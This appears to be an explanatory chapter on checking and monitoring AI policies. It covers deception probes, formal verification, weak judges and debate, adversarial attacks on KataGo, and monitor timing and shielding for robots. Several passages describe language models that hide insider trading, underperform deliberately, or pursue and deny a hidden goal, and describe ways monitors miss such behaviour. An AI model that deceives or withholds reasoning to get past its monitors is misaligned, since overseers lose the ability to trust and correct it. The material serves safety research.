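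A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because a large edit can put a network into a state that no real input produces. For example, when Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an autoencoder's explanation of its activations to mention a mouse. They ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The model often wrote "mouse" or "house" instead, but the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

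In another experiment, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model much more likely to give an odd one. This is stronger evidence because the edit gave the model no new number to copy and instead changed something it used in choosing its answer.

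### Plans in networks that play chess and Sokoban

A policy that produces no language can't explain its plans, so interventions matter even more. The neural network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero can propose a move in one forward pass, without a separate program searching through possible replies. It might do this by recognising familiar patterns or by working out some of the coming moves internally.

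Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on puzzles with a single best line of play. They used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations from one run with those from another:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position in which that move is no longer right.
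3. Copy the activations for one square of the board from the altered run into the original run.
4. Measure how far the odds of the correct move fall.

Patching activations on the squares where pieces would land later in the best line had unusually large effects, which would not be expected if the network only reacted to the current position. The researchers also disabled individual attention heads to find which ones carried information about those later moves between squares. They concluded that look-ahead plays an important part in many tactically complex positions, but they did not identify the exact algorithm or test whether the network compares alternative lines.

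Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, addressed the second question and found evidence that the network processes several lines of play and positions up to seven moves ahead. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

A policy may not follow a plan that a monitor finds in its activations. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles that the network "forgets", and argues that learned preferences about moves can override its look-ahead. A monitor that read the winning line from Leela's activations could therefore predict the wrong move.

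Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, also rewards planning, because a bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed a map of the network's planned route.

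They then tested whether the network used this map. In levels with a short route and a longer one, they added the probes' directions to the activations so that the map showed the longer route, and this could steer the network into taking it. The probes had therefore found information that the network used to choose its moves. A monitor with such a map could predict some bad pushes several moves ahead, which it could not do by checking each move as it happened.

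### When the data change

A probe can be useful even when it reads something the policy doesn't use. If age happened to predict bad loans, a probe for age could flag them even if the network didn't use age. But the probe would stop working once the correlation changed, like the loan classifier that relied on landlines.

Deception probes often have this weakness. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes probes that are trained on role-played deception and then tested on a model that hides insider trading or deliberately underperforms. These probes can pick up features that happen to accompany deception in the training examples. The activations did contain a better signal, since a probe restricted to between 8 and 15 well-chosen components nearly matched one trained on the new situations. But choosing those components required labelled examples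 from the new situations, which a monitor may not have.

Writing style can mislead a probe in a similar way. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plainly worded examples failed after trivial changes, but adding only four styles to the training data helped them handle styles they had not seen. Some of these probes detected instructions to deceive in the prompt rather than actual deception by the model. That could still be a useful warning of intent, but a monitor that treated it as proof of deception would wrongly flag truthful answers.

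More varied training data seem to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes kept improving at detecting side tasks as the number of training conversations grew from about 3,000 to 153,000, with no sign of levelling off.

### Who decides what counts as deception?

Researchers need reliable labels to train a probe and to test it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack clear examples of the most important kind of deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something.

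The same false statement can have several explanations. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be reacting to the name. A model told to play a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents may be writing fiction, as Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to be when it added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Researchers who told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, struggled to get it to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen might not be a lie.

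Labeling examples by their chain of thought identifies models that write down an intention to deceive, but it puts models that deceive without writing this down in the honest group. A probe that correctly detected these models would then appear to raise false alarms.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to detect a simpler target, statements that contradict what the model takes to be true, regardless of its motive. In most of their training data, the conversation itself showed the contradiction, as when a model misreported the result of a tool it had just used. Their probes might miss a model that misled someone with true statements.

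They also tested cases that nobody could label from the conversation alone. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny having this goal. The denial was a lie only because the model had the goal. The probe caught 94 percent of the lies with a 2 percent false-positive rate.

The probe caught only 2 percent of the model's denials, at the same false-positive rate, when the model dealt with free-tier customers, with whom it had learned to behave normally. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in that role. If so, the probe read the activations correctly, but a monitor would still have missed a model that promoted Bird Labs to other customers.

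In these tests, probing the activations had little advantage over asking a well-designed question. Across eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908. The question, scored by comparing each model's probabilities of admitting and denying a lie, reached 0.913.

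## Can a policy's actions be checked without understanding the policy?

A monitor can check some actions without knowing how the policy chose them. Suppose a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Finding those factors by dividing by each prime number in turn would take 23 tries, but checking them takes one multiplication, whether the program calculated the factors, remembered them or guessed. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply two factors in a fraction of a second, while no publicly known method can reliably find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

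### Answers that come with a certificate

Computer scientists use the word certificate for information that makes an answer easy to check. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is not prime. A proof in a formal language is a certificate for a theorem, because a small program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The prover can be far more capable than the verifier, because the verifier doesn't have to find the steps. But a person still has to read the theorem to check that it says what they wanted to prove.

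Code is easy to check in the same way if it has a complete specification. A sorting program's output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input, including duplicates. If the specification omits the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Checking one output doesn't establish that the program sorts every possible list correctly. For that, someone has to supply a proof about the code itself.

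Most real actions come without a certificate. An agent's deletion of a file may be acceptable because nobody will ever need it, but no short calculation can establish that. Certifying that an action is the best one available is even harder, because that is a claim about all the alternatives. Partial certificates are more common. A coding agent can attach a test that failed before its change and passes afterwards, which shows that the change fixed that fault but not that the rest of the program still works.

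### Search as a check on intuition

A game-playing program can check a move by exploring what might follow. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind built for chess, shogi and Go, does this, as does KataGo, the Go program studied in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). The neural network in such a program has a policy head, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value head, which estimates who will win. Leela's network can look ahead within a single forward pass, but the explicit look-ahead in these programs is done by a separate search program.

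On each visit to the current position s, the search tries the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, and P(s,a) is the policy head's probability for it. N(s) counts the visits to the position, including the current one, and N(s,a) counts how often the search has already tried the move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions, and the second favours moves that have a high probability from the policy head but have been tried little. The search applies the same rule at later positions until it reaches a new one, which the value head evaluates. After the search, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

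Suppose there are two moves, a tempting capture (A) and a quiet move (B). The policy head gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. Values run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), c is 1, and Q starts at 0. The first visit to A returns 0.2 because the position just after the capture looks good, but every later visit includes the opponent's strong reply and returns −0.6. Every visit to B returns 0.3.

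| Visit | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.28 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.35 | B | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | B | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | B | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.42 | A | −0.6 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.43 | B | 0.3 |
| 8 | 0.23 | 0.41 | B | 0.3 |

After eight visits, the search has tried B five times and A three times. So the program plays B, although the policy head gave A four times the probability it gave B.

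The −0.6 that changed the decision came from the same network as the original preference. If the value head had also failed to account for the strong reply and rated those positions at 0.5, all eight visits would have gone to A. The search applies the rules of Go exactly, so it makes no mistakes about which positions can arise. But Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so the search can rarely play every line out to the end and has to rely on the network's estimates where it stops.

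Wang and colleagues found a serious fault in KataGo's estimates. They trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent lets KataGo build a group of stones in a closed ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimates do not reflect the danger until it is too late to save the group. More search reduced the problem but did not remove it. The opponent won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that did not search. With 4,096 visits per move, the same version is much stronger than the best human players, but the opponent still won 95.7 percent of games. Against a closely related version with 10 million visits, it won 72 percent.

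Training gives the network and the search little chance to correct a shared error of this kind. KataGo learns from games against itself, and its policy head learns to imitate the result of the search, which depends on the value head. If neither side in these games exploits ring-shaped groups, the games provide no evidence that the estimates are wrong. KataGo's developer later added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attack of the same type still won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

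People find these ring-shaped positions easy to handle, and most amateurs can beat the opponent that beats KataGo. A much weaker player could therefore catch this mistake, because her errors are different from KataGo's. A simple written rule can also help when people already know which mistake to forbid. An earlier attack had made KataGo pass when it was behind on points. Wang and colleagues stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result, which left it about as strong as before.

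### Proving a claim about every input in a region

Search examines one position at a time, whereas formal verification of a neural network tries to prove a claim about every input in a stated region. Testing cannot prove such a claim when the region contains infinitely many inputs. Formal verification treats the network as a set of equations and doesn't require anyone to know what the network's parts represent.

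Many networks are built from units called ReLUs. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose a tiny network controls a car's brakes. Its input x is the car's distance in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and its output y is the braking strength:

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. She can start by following the bounds through the network:

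1. Since x is between −1 and 1, h₁ is between 0 and 1.
2. Since −x is also between −1 and 1, h₂ is between 0 and 1.
3. So y is between 0 and 2.

This bound is true but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows h₁ and h₂ to both be 1, which would require the car to be a metre to the right and a metre to the left at once. The engineer can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y equals x, so y is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, so y is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

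If she had claimed that y never exceeds 0.9, the input x = 1 would be a counterexample. Anyone could confirm it by running the network once, so a counterexample is a certificate that a claim is false. A certificate that a claim is true has to cover every case, and each ReLU can double the number of cases. With 300 ReLUs, there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) show that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method that can always find one or rule one out takes time that, in the worst case, grows enormously as networks get larger. Most computer scientists doubt that a method that avoids this growth exists. Many networks are much easier to verify than the worst case.

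### Advising aircraft to turn

Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system had used a table of more than 2 gigabytes to choose its advice. Engineers were exploring replacing the table with 45 neural networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together would fit in 3 megabytes. Each network takes the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft and scores five kinds of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

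The Reluplex method allows a ReLU's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent while it searches for a violation, and repairs them one by one. It splits a ReLU into two cases only after five repairs. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the rest often needed no splitting at all. These are some of the claims that the researchers checked:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| With the other aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
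| With a distant and much slower aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Ran out of time on the 1 network tested |
| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested |

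The last result exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, which engineers had also seen in simulations and planned to correct by retraining. The 35 failures, however, came from a mistaken claim about how the networks should behave. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, and the researchers later learned that this was acceptable. A verifier can show that a network breaks a rule, but people have to decide whether the rule is right.

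The proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and they acknowledge that their method of limiting the resulting errors does not fully guarantee a correct answer.

### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2017. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with time limits totaling six hours. In 2017, proving the claim about distant aircraft for 41 networks took about four and a half days. The networks in the 2026 competition ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to 138 million.

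| Network | Parameters | Questions | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | 80 | All answered |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 186 | All answered |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36 counterexamples, no proofs |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | All proved |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor measure of how much a verifier has proved about it. For VGG16, the verifier checked whether small changes to the pixels of particular images could change the classifier's answer. A proof that they can't applies only to slight variations of one photograph, whereas the properties checked for ACAS Xu covered whole types of encounter between aircraft.

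Language models are even harder to check. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a bounding method to GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The method is meant to guarantee that the predicted next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers inside the network. At one size of change, the success rate was 54 percent with a safety factor of 1.5, but sampling showed that some of the bounds were wrong. A factor of 2 removed all the errors that sampling could find, but lowered the success rate to 40 percent. Because the factor was chosen this way, the bounds could still be wrong in cases that nobody sampled, so the result is weaker than a full proof. Replacing a word would also probably change the numbers by far more than these bounds allow.

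The competition accepts a claim that a property is false only if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. It does not yet require a certificate for a claim that a property is true, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring one as a longer-term goal. Such checks matter because verifiers make mistakes. The tool NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 58.

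For two small image classifiers with about 70,000 parameters each, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties were true, while the next-best tool could prove only 123. ACT received full credit because no other tool had found a counterexample. But the test's designers had removed the cases in which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the test may fail to expose faulty verifiers. Without certificates, we can't tell from the results whether ACT outperformed the other tools or gave wrong answers.

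The same problem applies to verifiers that AI systems write. Vibecheck, the competition's second-best tool, was developed over two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. None of its answers in the main part of the competition were marked wrong. If it also produced proofs that a small, trusted program could check, its users would not have to trust the tool or the agent that wrote it.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

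If a network is too hard to verify, engineers can train a simpler policy to copy it and verify the copy. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, do this with decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?" Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record each situation and the action it chose.
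2. Train a tree to choose the same actions, giving more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the data, train a new tree and repeat. Keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because the tree's mistakes can lead to situations the network would never have reached. In the second step, VIPER weights each situation by the difference in value between the network's action and the worst action. If these are worth 10 and 0 points, the weight is 10, but if they are worth 10 and 9.5, it is 0.5.

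Bastani and colleagues tested the method on a simple version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to keep a bouncing ball from falling off the screen. They proved that whenever the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, the tree returns it there within 40 steps. Each return is also a new start, so the tree can keep the ball in play indefinitely.

The verifier also found a starting position from which the tree would lose, even though it had earned a perfect score in play. The researchers fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, which changed the game rather than the policy. This was harmless in a game they had designed, but an engineer usually can't change the environment to suit a controller.

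A proof of this kind covers the tree and not the network it came from, so engineers benefit from it only if they run the tree instead of the network. The network could still lose from positions where the two would act differently. People also may not understand the tree any better than they understood the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's trees can grow too large for a person to work through, although a computer can always list the conditions that led to an action.

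### Can weaker models judge stronger ones?

When an answer comes with a full certificate, even a simple program can check the most capable model's answer. For other answers, developers often use a language model as the judge, which may be weaker than the model it judges. How well this works depends on the task.

Models can judge answers in mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning without special training, but *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes their scores as noisy, biased and poorly calibrated. The models' accuracy varies widely, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task. The paper studies how to combine many weak judges, which helps most when the judges make different mistakes.

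Using a stronger judge does not always help. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compares GPT-4o with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, as judges that help to select correct answers. The smaller model came close to GPT-4o on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and when a strong model had written the answers, but neither judge improved the results much in any of these cases.

A strong model's mistakes may be both rarer and harder to recognise. Suppose a weak model is right half the time, and a judge accepts 90 percent of its correct answers and 20 percent of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers raises the share that are correct from 50 to about 82 percent. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time, but its mistakes are so plausible that the judge accepts 80 percent of them along with 90 percent of its correct answers, the share rises only from 90 to about 91 percent.

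Another problem is that open-ended questions often have no agreed right answer. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80 percent of the time when judging answers. But the order of the answers influenced their judgments, and they favoured longer answers and their own. A stronger model could learn to exploit these biases.

Debate is meant to make the judge's task easier. Two strong models argue for different answers, and each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. The judge may then need to check only one disputed step, just as a verifier given a counterexample doesn't have to search for one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports this approach, but notes that the biases Zheng and colleagues found also matter when judging debates. It also discusses 2024 work in which Kirchner and colleagues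 trained models to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. That training made the reasoning easier to follow, but did not necessarily make the conclusions true.

Developers can send some answers to a more reliable check than the weak judge. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies rules for deciding when to accept or reject an answer based on a weak check alone and when to use a reliable one. For example, a developer might accept answers that the weak judge scores above 0.9, reject those below 0.2 and send the rest to an expert. As with the activity that OpenAI's probes do not flag, she would also need to send the expert a random sample of the high-scoring answers to estimate how many are wrong.

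Access to an agent's reasoning can help a monitor judge the agent's behaviour, as OpenAI's 2025 tests of weak monitors showed. But the reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct judgement, because the agent can leave out whatever the monitor most needs to know.

### What a correct check can still miss

A proof is only as useful as the specification it starts from. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, visit the break room at least once, and never be in the conference room while it is occupied. In temporal logic, a language for describing behaviour over time, part of this specification is

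□◇(office 1) ∧ □◇(office 2) ∧ □(occupied ⇒ not in conference room),

where □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Together, □◇ means that something keeps happening forever. A model checker can explore every possible run of a simplified model of the building and either confirm the specification or produce a run that breaks it. But a robot that knocked over someone's coffee on every trip would still satisfy the formula.

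The proof also assumes that the model matches the world. If the robot's sensor registers the conference room as empty whenever people sit still, the robot could interrupt meetings without breaking its rule in the model. Bastani and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with a cart that balances a pole. To make one proof possible, they replaced the true equations of motion with a simpler approximation and considered only the first ten time steps. Likewise, Katz and colleagues proved claims about which advice the ACAS Xu networks give, but left for future work whether aircraft that follow the advice avoid each other.

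Most of these checks do not test the reasons behind an action, but formal verification can test whether one particular input matters. Take the loan classifier that relied on whether applicants had a landline. A verifier could run two copies of the classifier side by side and try to prove that

f(applicant, landline) = f(applicant, no landline)

for every possible combination of the other details. If it succeeded, the landline box could not be affecting any decision. Katz and colleagues described this kind of comparison in 2017, but it doubles the number of ReLUs, and they could complete such proofs only for small networks. The 2026 competition introduced a new format for stating questions that compare several runs of a network.

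Even after a successful proof, the bank's classifier might keep refusing the same people by using an applicant's address to estimate how settled the household is. The proof would still be correct, because it covers changes to the landline box with the address held fixed. To catch this, someone would have to suspect the address as well.

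## What can a monitor do when the policy acts faster than it can check?

Suppose a robot arm's controller sends 50 commands a second and a monitor takes two seconds to review one. By the time the monitor flags a bad command, the arm has carried out 100 more and, at half a metre per second, travelled a metre.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam et al., 2026), a survey of robotics research, points out that the useful response time depends on the physical process. A robot can plan slowly while it corrects its grip quickly, as long as the plan and the corrections stay consistent. A two-second review may be quick enough to stop an arm from packing the wrong box, but too slow to stop it from knocking over a glass.

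### Racing an action that has already started

Psychologists study a human version of this problem with the stop-signal task. A person presses a key as fast as she can when a shape appears, but on some trials a tone signals that she should not press it. In 1984, Logan and Cowan proposed that her behaviour depends on a race between two processes. The research programme Science of Behavior Change (2017) describes a "go" process that starts with the shape and a "stop" process that starts with the tone, with whichever finishes first determining what she does.

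The same model applies to a policy and its monitor. If T is the time at which a harmful action is complete and M is the time at which the monitor's stop takes effect, then

P(action escapes) = P(T < M).

Suppose the durations of harmful actions are normally distributed, with a mean of 600 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100. The monitor needs 500 milliseconds from the same starting point to spot the problem and halt the action. That is one standard deviation below the mean, so about 16 percent of the actions finish before the monitor can stop them.

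| Time the monitor needs | Actions that escape |
|---|---|
| 400 ms | 2% |
| 500 ms | 16% |
| 600 ms | 50% |
| 700 ms | 84% |

The share of actions that escape depends on how much the monitor's time varies, as well as on its average. If the monitor's time also varied, with the same average of 500 milliseconds and an independent standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, about 24 percent would escape. The table also assumes that the monitor detects every harmful action. If it detected only 81 percent of them, and its speed were unrelated to whether it was right, a monitor that took exactly 500 milliseconds would stop about 68 percent (0.81 × 0.84).

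*On the ability to inhibit thought and action* (2014) explains that nobody can directly observe when a person's stop process finishes, so researchers estimate it with the race model. Suppose the stop tone sounds 250 milliseconds after the shape appears, and the person still presses the key on 16 percent of those trials. If 16 percent of her ordinary responses are complete by 500 milliseconds after the shape, stopping must have taken her about 250 milliseconds, the difference between the two times. An engineer could test a robot the same way, by sending stop signals at different delays and counting the actions that still happen.

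Logan and Cowan's model assumes that the two processes do not affect each other. This may be false for a machine, because a monitor that shares a processor with the policy could slow down just when the policy is busiest.

The deadline can also come well before the action ends. *The Point of No Return* (Logan, 2015) reviews research on when a person becomes irrevocably committed to an action. For a machine, the corresponding moment is the last point when stopping would still prevent the harm. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop, so a warning 20 metres from a pedestrian comes too late.

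### Approval, sampling and escalation

The simplest option is to make the robot wait for the monitor to approve each command before carrying it out. The monitor can then stop every bad command it recognises. But at two seconds per review, checking one minute's 3,000 commands would take 100 minutes, and the arm can't always pause safely mid-movement.

Approval works better for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as deleting a database. The developer has to decide beforehand which actions need approval. If a person gives the approval and nearly every request is harmless, Bainbridge's doubts about human vigilance apply too.

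A second option is to let the policy act and review a random sample afterwards. This causes no delay, but it cannot prevent the actions it reviews. If the monitor reviews a share p of all actions and n of them are bad, the chance that at least one bad action lands in the sample is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a monitor checks a random 5 percent of actions, the chance that it checks at least one bad action is 5 percent when there is only one, about 51 percent when there are 14, and about 95 percent when there are 59. Sampling is therefore useful for finding recurring faults but unreliable for catching a single disastrous action.

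A developer can also escalate only the uncertain cases to the slow monitor. If the policy issues 50 commands a second and each review takes two seconds, one reviewer can check at most 1 percent of the commands. If the policy escalates more than that, the queue keeps growing. The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits for each answer.

Escalation depends on a good trigger. If the trigger is the policy's own low confidence, mistakes the policy makes with high confidence will not reach the reviewer. A more sensitive trigger will catch some of these mistakes, but when harmful actions are rare, most of the cases it escalates will be false alarms, as in the example of 100 harmful actions in a million.

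### How SOFAI decides to think longer

SOFAI, which combines a fast solver and a slow one, has an explicit rule for escalation. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, in which a separate module calls the slow solver only if there is enough time and memory and the expected improvement justifies the resources the solver would use.

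Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025), turned this into an algorithm for finding a route across a grid:

1. The fast solver proposes a move and states its confidence. The module's trust is the lower of that confidence and the share of the fast solver's past moves that broke no constraint.
2. If the route is going about as well as usual and the trust is higher than a risk-aversion setting between 0 and 1, the module keeps the move.
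3. If not, the module divides the time it expects the slow solver to take by the time remaining. If the result is above 1, it keeps the fast move.
4. Occasionally the module picks a solver at random, so that it continues to gather experience of both.
5. In all other cases, it calls the slow solver if the expected gain in reward is at least as large as the cost from step 3, minus an adjustment.

The module sets the adjustment by replaying past routes with only the slow solver and checking whether the results would have been better. To illustrate the earlier steps, suppose the fast solver is 90 percent confident but only 70 percent of its past moves were clean. Its trust is 0.7, so with risk aversion at 0.8 the module checks whether to use the slow solver. If that solver needs 200 milliseconds and 1,000 remain, it would use 0.2 of the remaining time.

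The researchers tested SOFAI on 10 grids with 500 routes each. Every move cost 4 points, every broken constraint cost 50, and reaching the goal earned 10. These are the averages with the fast solver that scored best, which moved at random a quarter of the time:

| | Time | Reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 ms | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 70 ms | −122 | 9.4 |

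Raising the rule's risk aversion from 0 to 1 increased its use of the slow solver from 22 to 34 percent and cut the average number of broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94.

The gain in quality is less reliable than the saving in time. With a fast solver that always moved at random, SOFAI scored −213, slightly worse than the slow solver alone. In another test, with three penalised kinds of move instead of four, the slow solver alone averaged −40, while one version of SOFAI using the fast solver from the table averaged −104.

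Step 3 would be dangerous in a robot. When time runs out, SOFAI keeps the move it had just flagged for checking. On a grid this loses some points, but a robot working next to a person needs to default to an action known to be safe whenever there is no time to check.

### A simple check with a way out

Engineers can do the slow analysis before the policy runs. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller proposes each command. A small check tests whether the command is safe, and a simple fallback controller takes over if it isn't. Engineers have to verify only the check and the fallback, which is far easier than formally verifying a large network.

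The check has to establish that the fallback could still rescue the system after the command. Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse cart towards a wall at 2 metres per second and sends a command every 0.02 seconds. The fallback is to brake, which slows the cart by 2 metres per second each second. From speed v with braking b, the cart needs

v² / (2b) = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre

to stop. When the cart is 1.05 metres from the wall, the controller proposes to keep going at the same speed. That would bring the cart to 1.01 metres, where the brakes could still stop it, so the check accepts. The controller then proposes the same again, which would bring the cart to 0.97 metres. The check refuses, the fallback brakes, and the cart stops a centimetre from the wall.

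The arithmetic takes far less than 0.02 seconds, and it supports a guarantee. If the cart starts where it can stop before the wall, and every accepted command leaves it able to do so, it will never hit the wall, whatever the learned controller proposes. The guarantee holds even for unseen inputs, but it covers only collisions with the wall, so the cart could still deliver the wrong parcel.

The guarantee also depends on the brakes, accurate distance readings, the check running at every step, and nothing moving into the gap. On a wet floor where the brakes slow the cart by only 1.5 metres per second each second, the cart would hit the wall at about 1 metre per second. Engineers can assume this weaker braking from the start, but then the cart will begin braking 1.33 metres from the wall even on a dry floor.

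Braking is a good fallback for a cart, but a drone that cuts its motors falls, and a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash. Such machines need a fallback that keeps them under control, and the monitor has to switch to it early enough for it to work.

Shielding applies the same idea to policies that choose between separate actions. Take a delivery robot that uses one unit of battery per turn, whether it moves one square or waits, and must never run out away from its charger. Before the robot starts work, a program finds the safe states:

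1. Begin with every state that obeys the rule.
2. Remove any state in which all the available actions lead to a state outside the set. A robot two squares from the charger with one unit left has not broken the rule yet, but it will whatever it does.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove. For instance, removing that state means that a robot three squares away with two units left is also doomed.

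The program ends up with the states in which the robot has at least as many units left as there are squares to the charger. While the robot works, the shield only has to look up whether each proposed action leads to one of these states. If the robot is six squares away with seven units left, the shield lets it wait or head back but blocks a move further away, even if the policy ranks that move highest.

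If someone might close a door on the robot's route, the program has to keep only the states from which the robot can get back even with the door closed. As with other proofs about a model, the guarantee fails if the model leaves out something that can happen. Engineers can't avoid this by modelling everything, since ten quantities with 100 possible values each already give 10²⁰ states.

### Monitors for robots at work

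Nobody can write a short formula that defines what counts as folding a cloth properly. For tasks like this, researchers have built monitors that estimate whether a robot is failing, and have measured the monitors' error rates rather than proving them correct.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes Sentinel, which pairs a fast check with a slow one. The policies it monitors predict a sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then predict again, so that successive predictions overlap. If a robot first plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again, something is probably wrong. These policies can also choose at random between equally good plans. Sentinel therefore draws many predictions each time, measures the distance D between the old and new distributions for the overlapping moments, and adds up the distances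 as the run goes on:

score = D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …

Sentinel's fast check raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold that only about 5 percent of successful runs exceed. The slow check is a vision-language model that judges whether the robot is making progress. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task and the time limit. Sentinel flags a failure if either check raises an alarm.

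The two checks catch different failures. In a simulated box-closing task where the policy tended to behave erratically, the fast check detected 99 percent of failures and gave false alarms in 6 percent of successful runs. It caught only 44 percent of failures when the robot failed steadily, for example by stalling. Adding the vision-language model raised this to 93 percent but also increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percent.

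Agia also tested Sentinel on 20 runs in which a real robot pushed a chair, half of them failures:

| | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check | 80% | 10% | 9.8 s |
| Vision-language model | 90% | 0% | 12.9 s |
| Both | 100% | 10% | 9.6 s |

With so few runs, a monitor that catches only 74 percent of failures would catch ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The alarm times are probably too favourable as well, because they apparently leave out the wait for the vision-language model's reply. That reply took 14.0 seconds on average, but the average alarm time was 12.9 seconds. Agia argues that slow replies matter less here because a robot that is merely stalling doesn't need urgent intervention.

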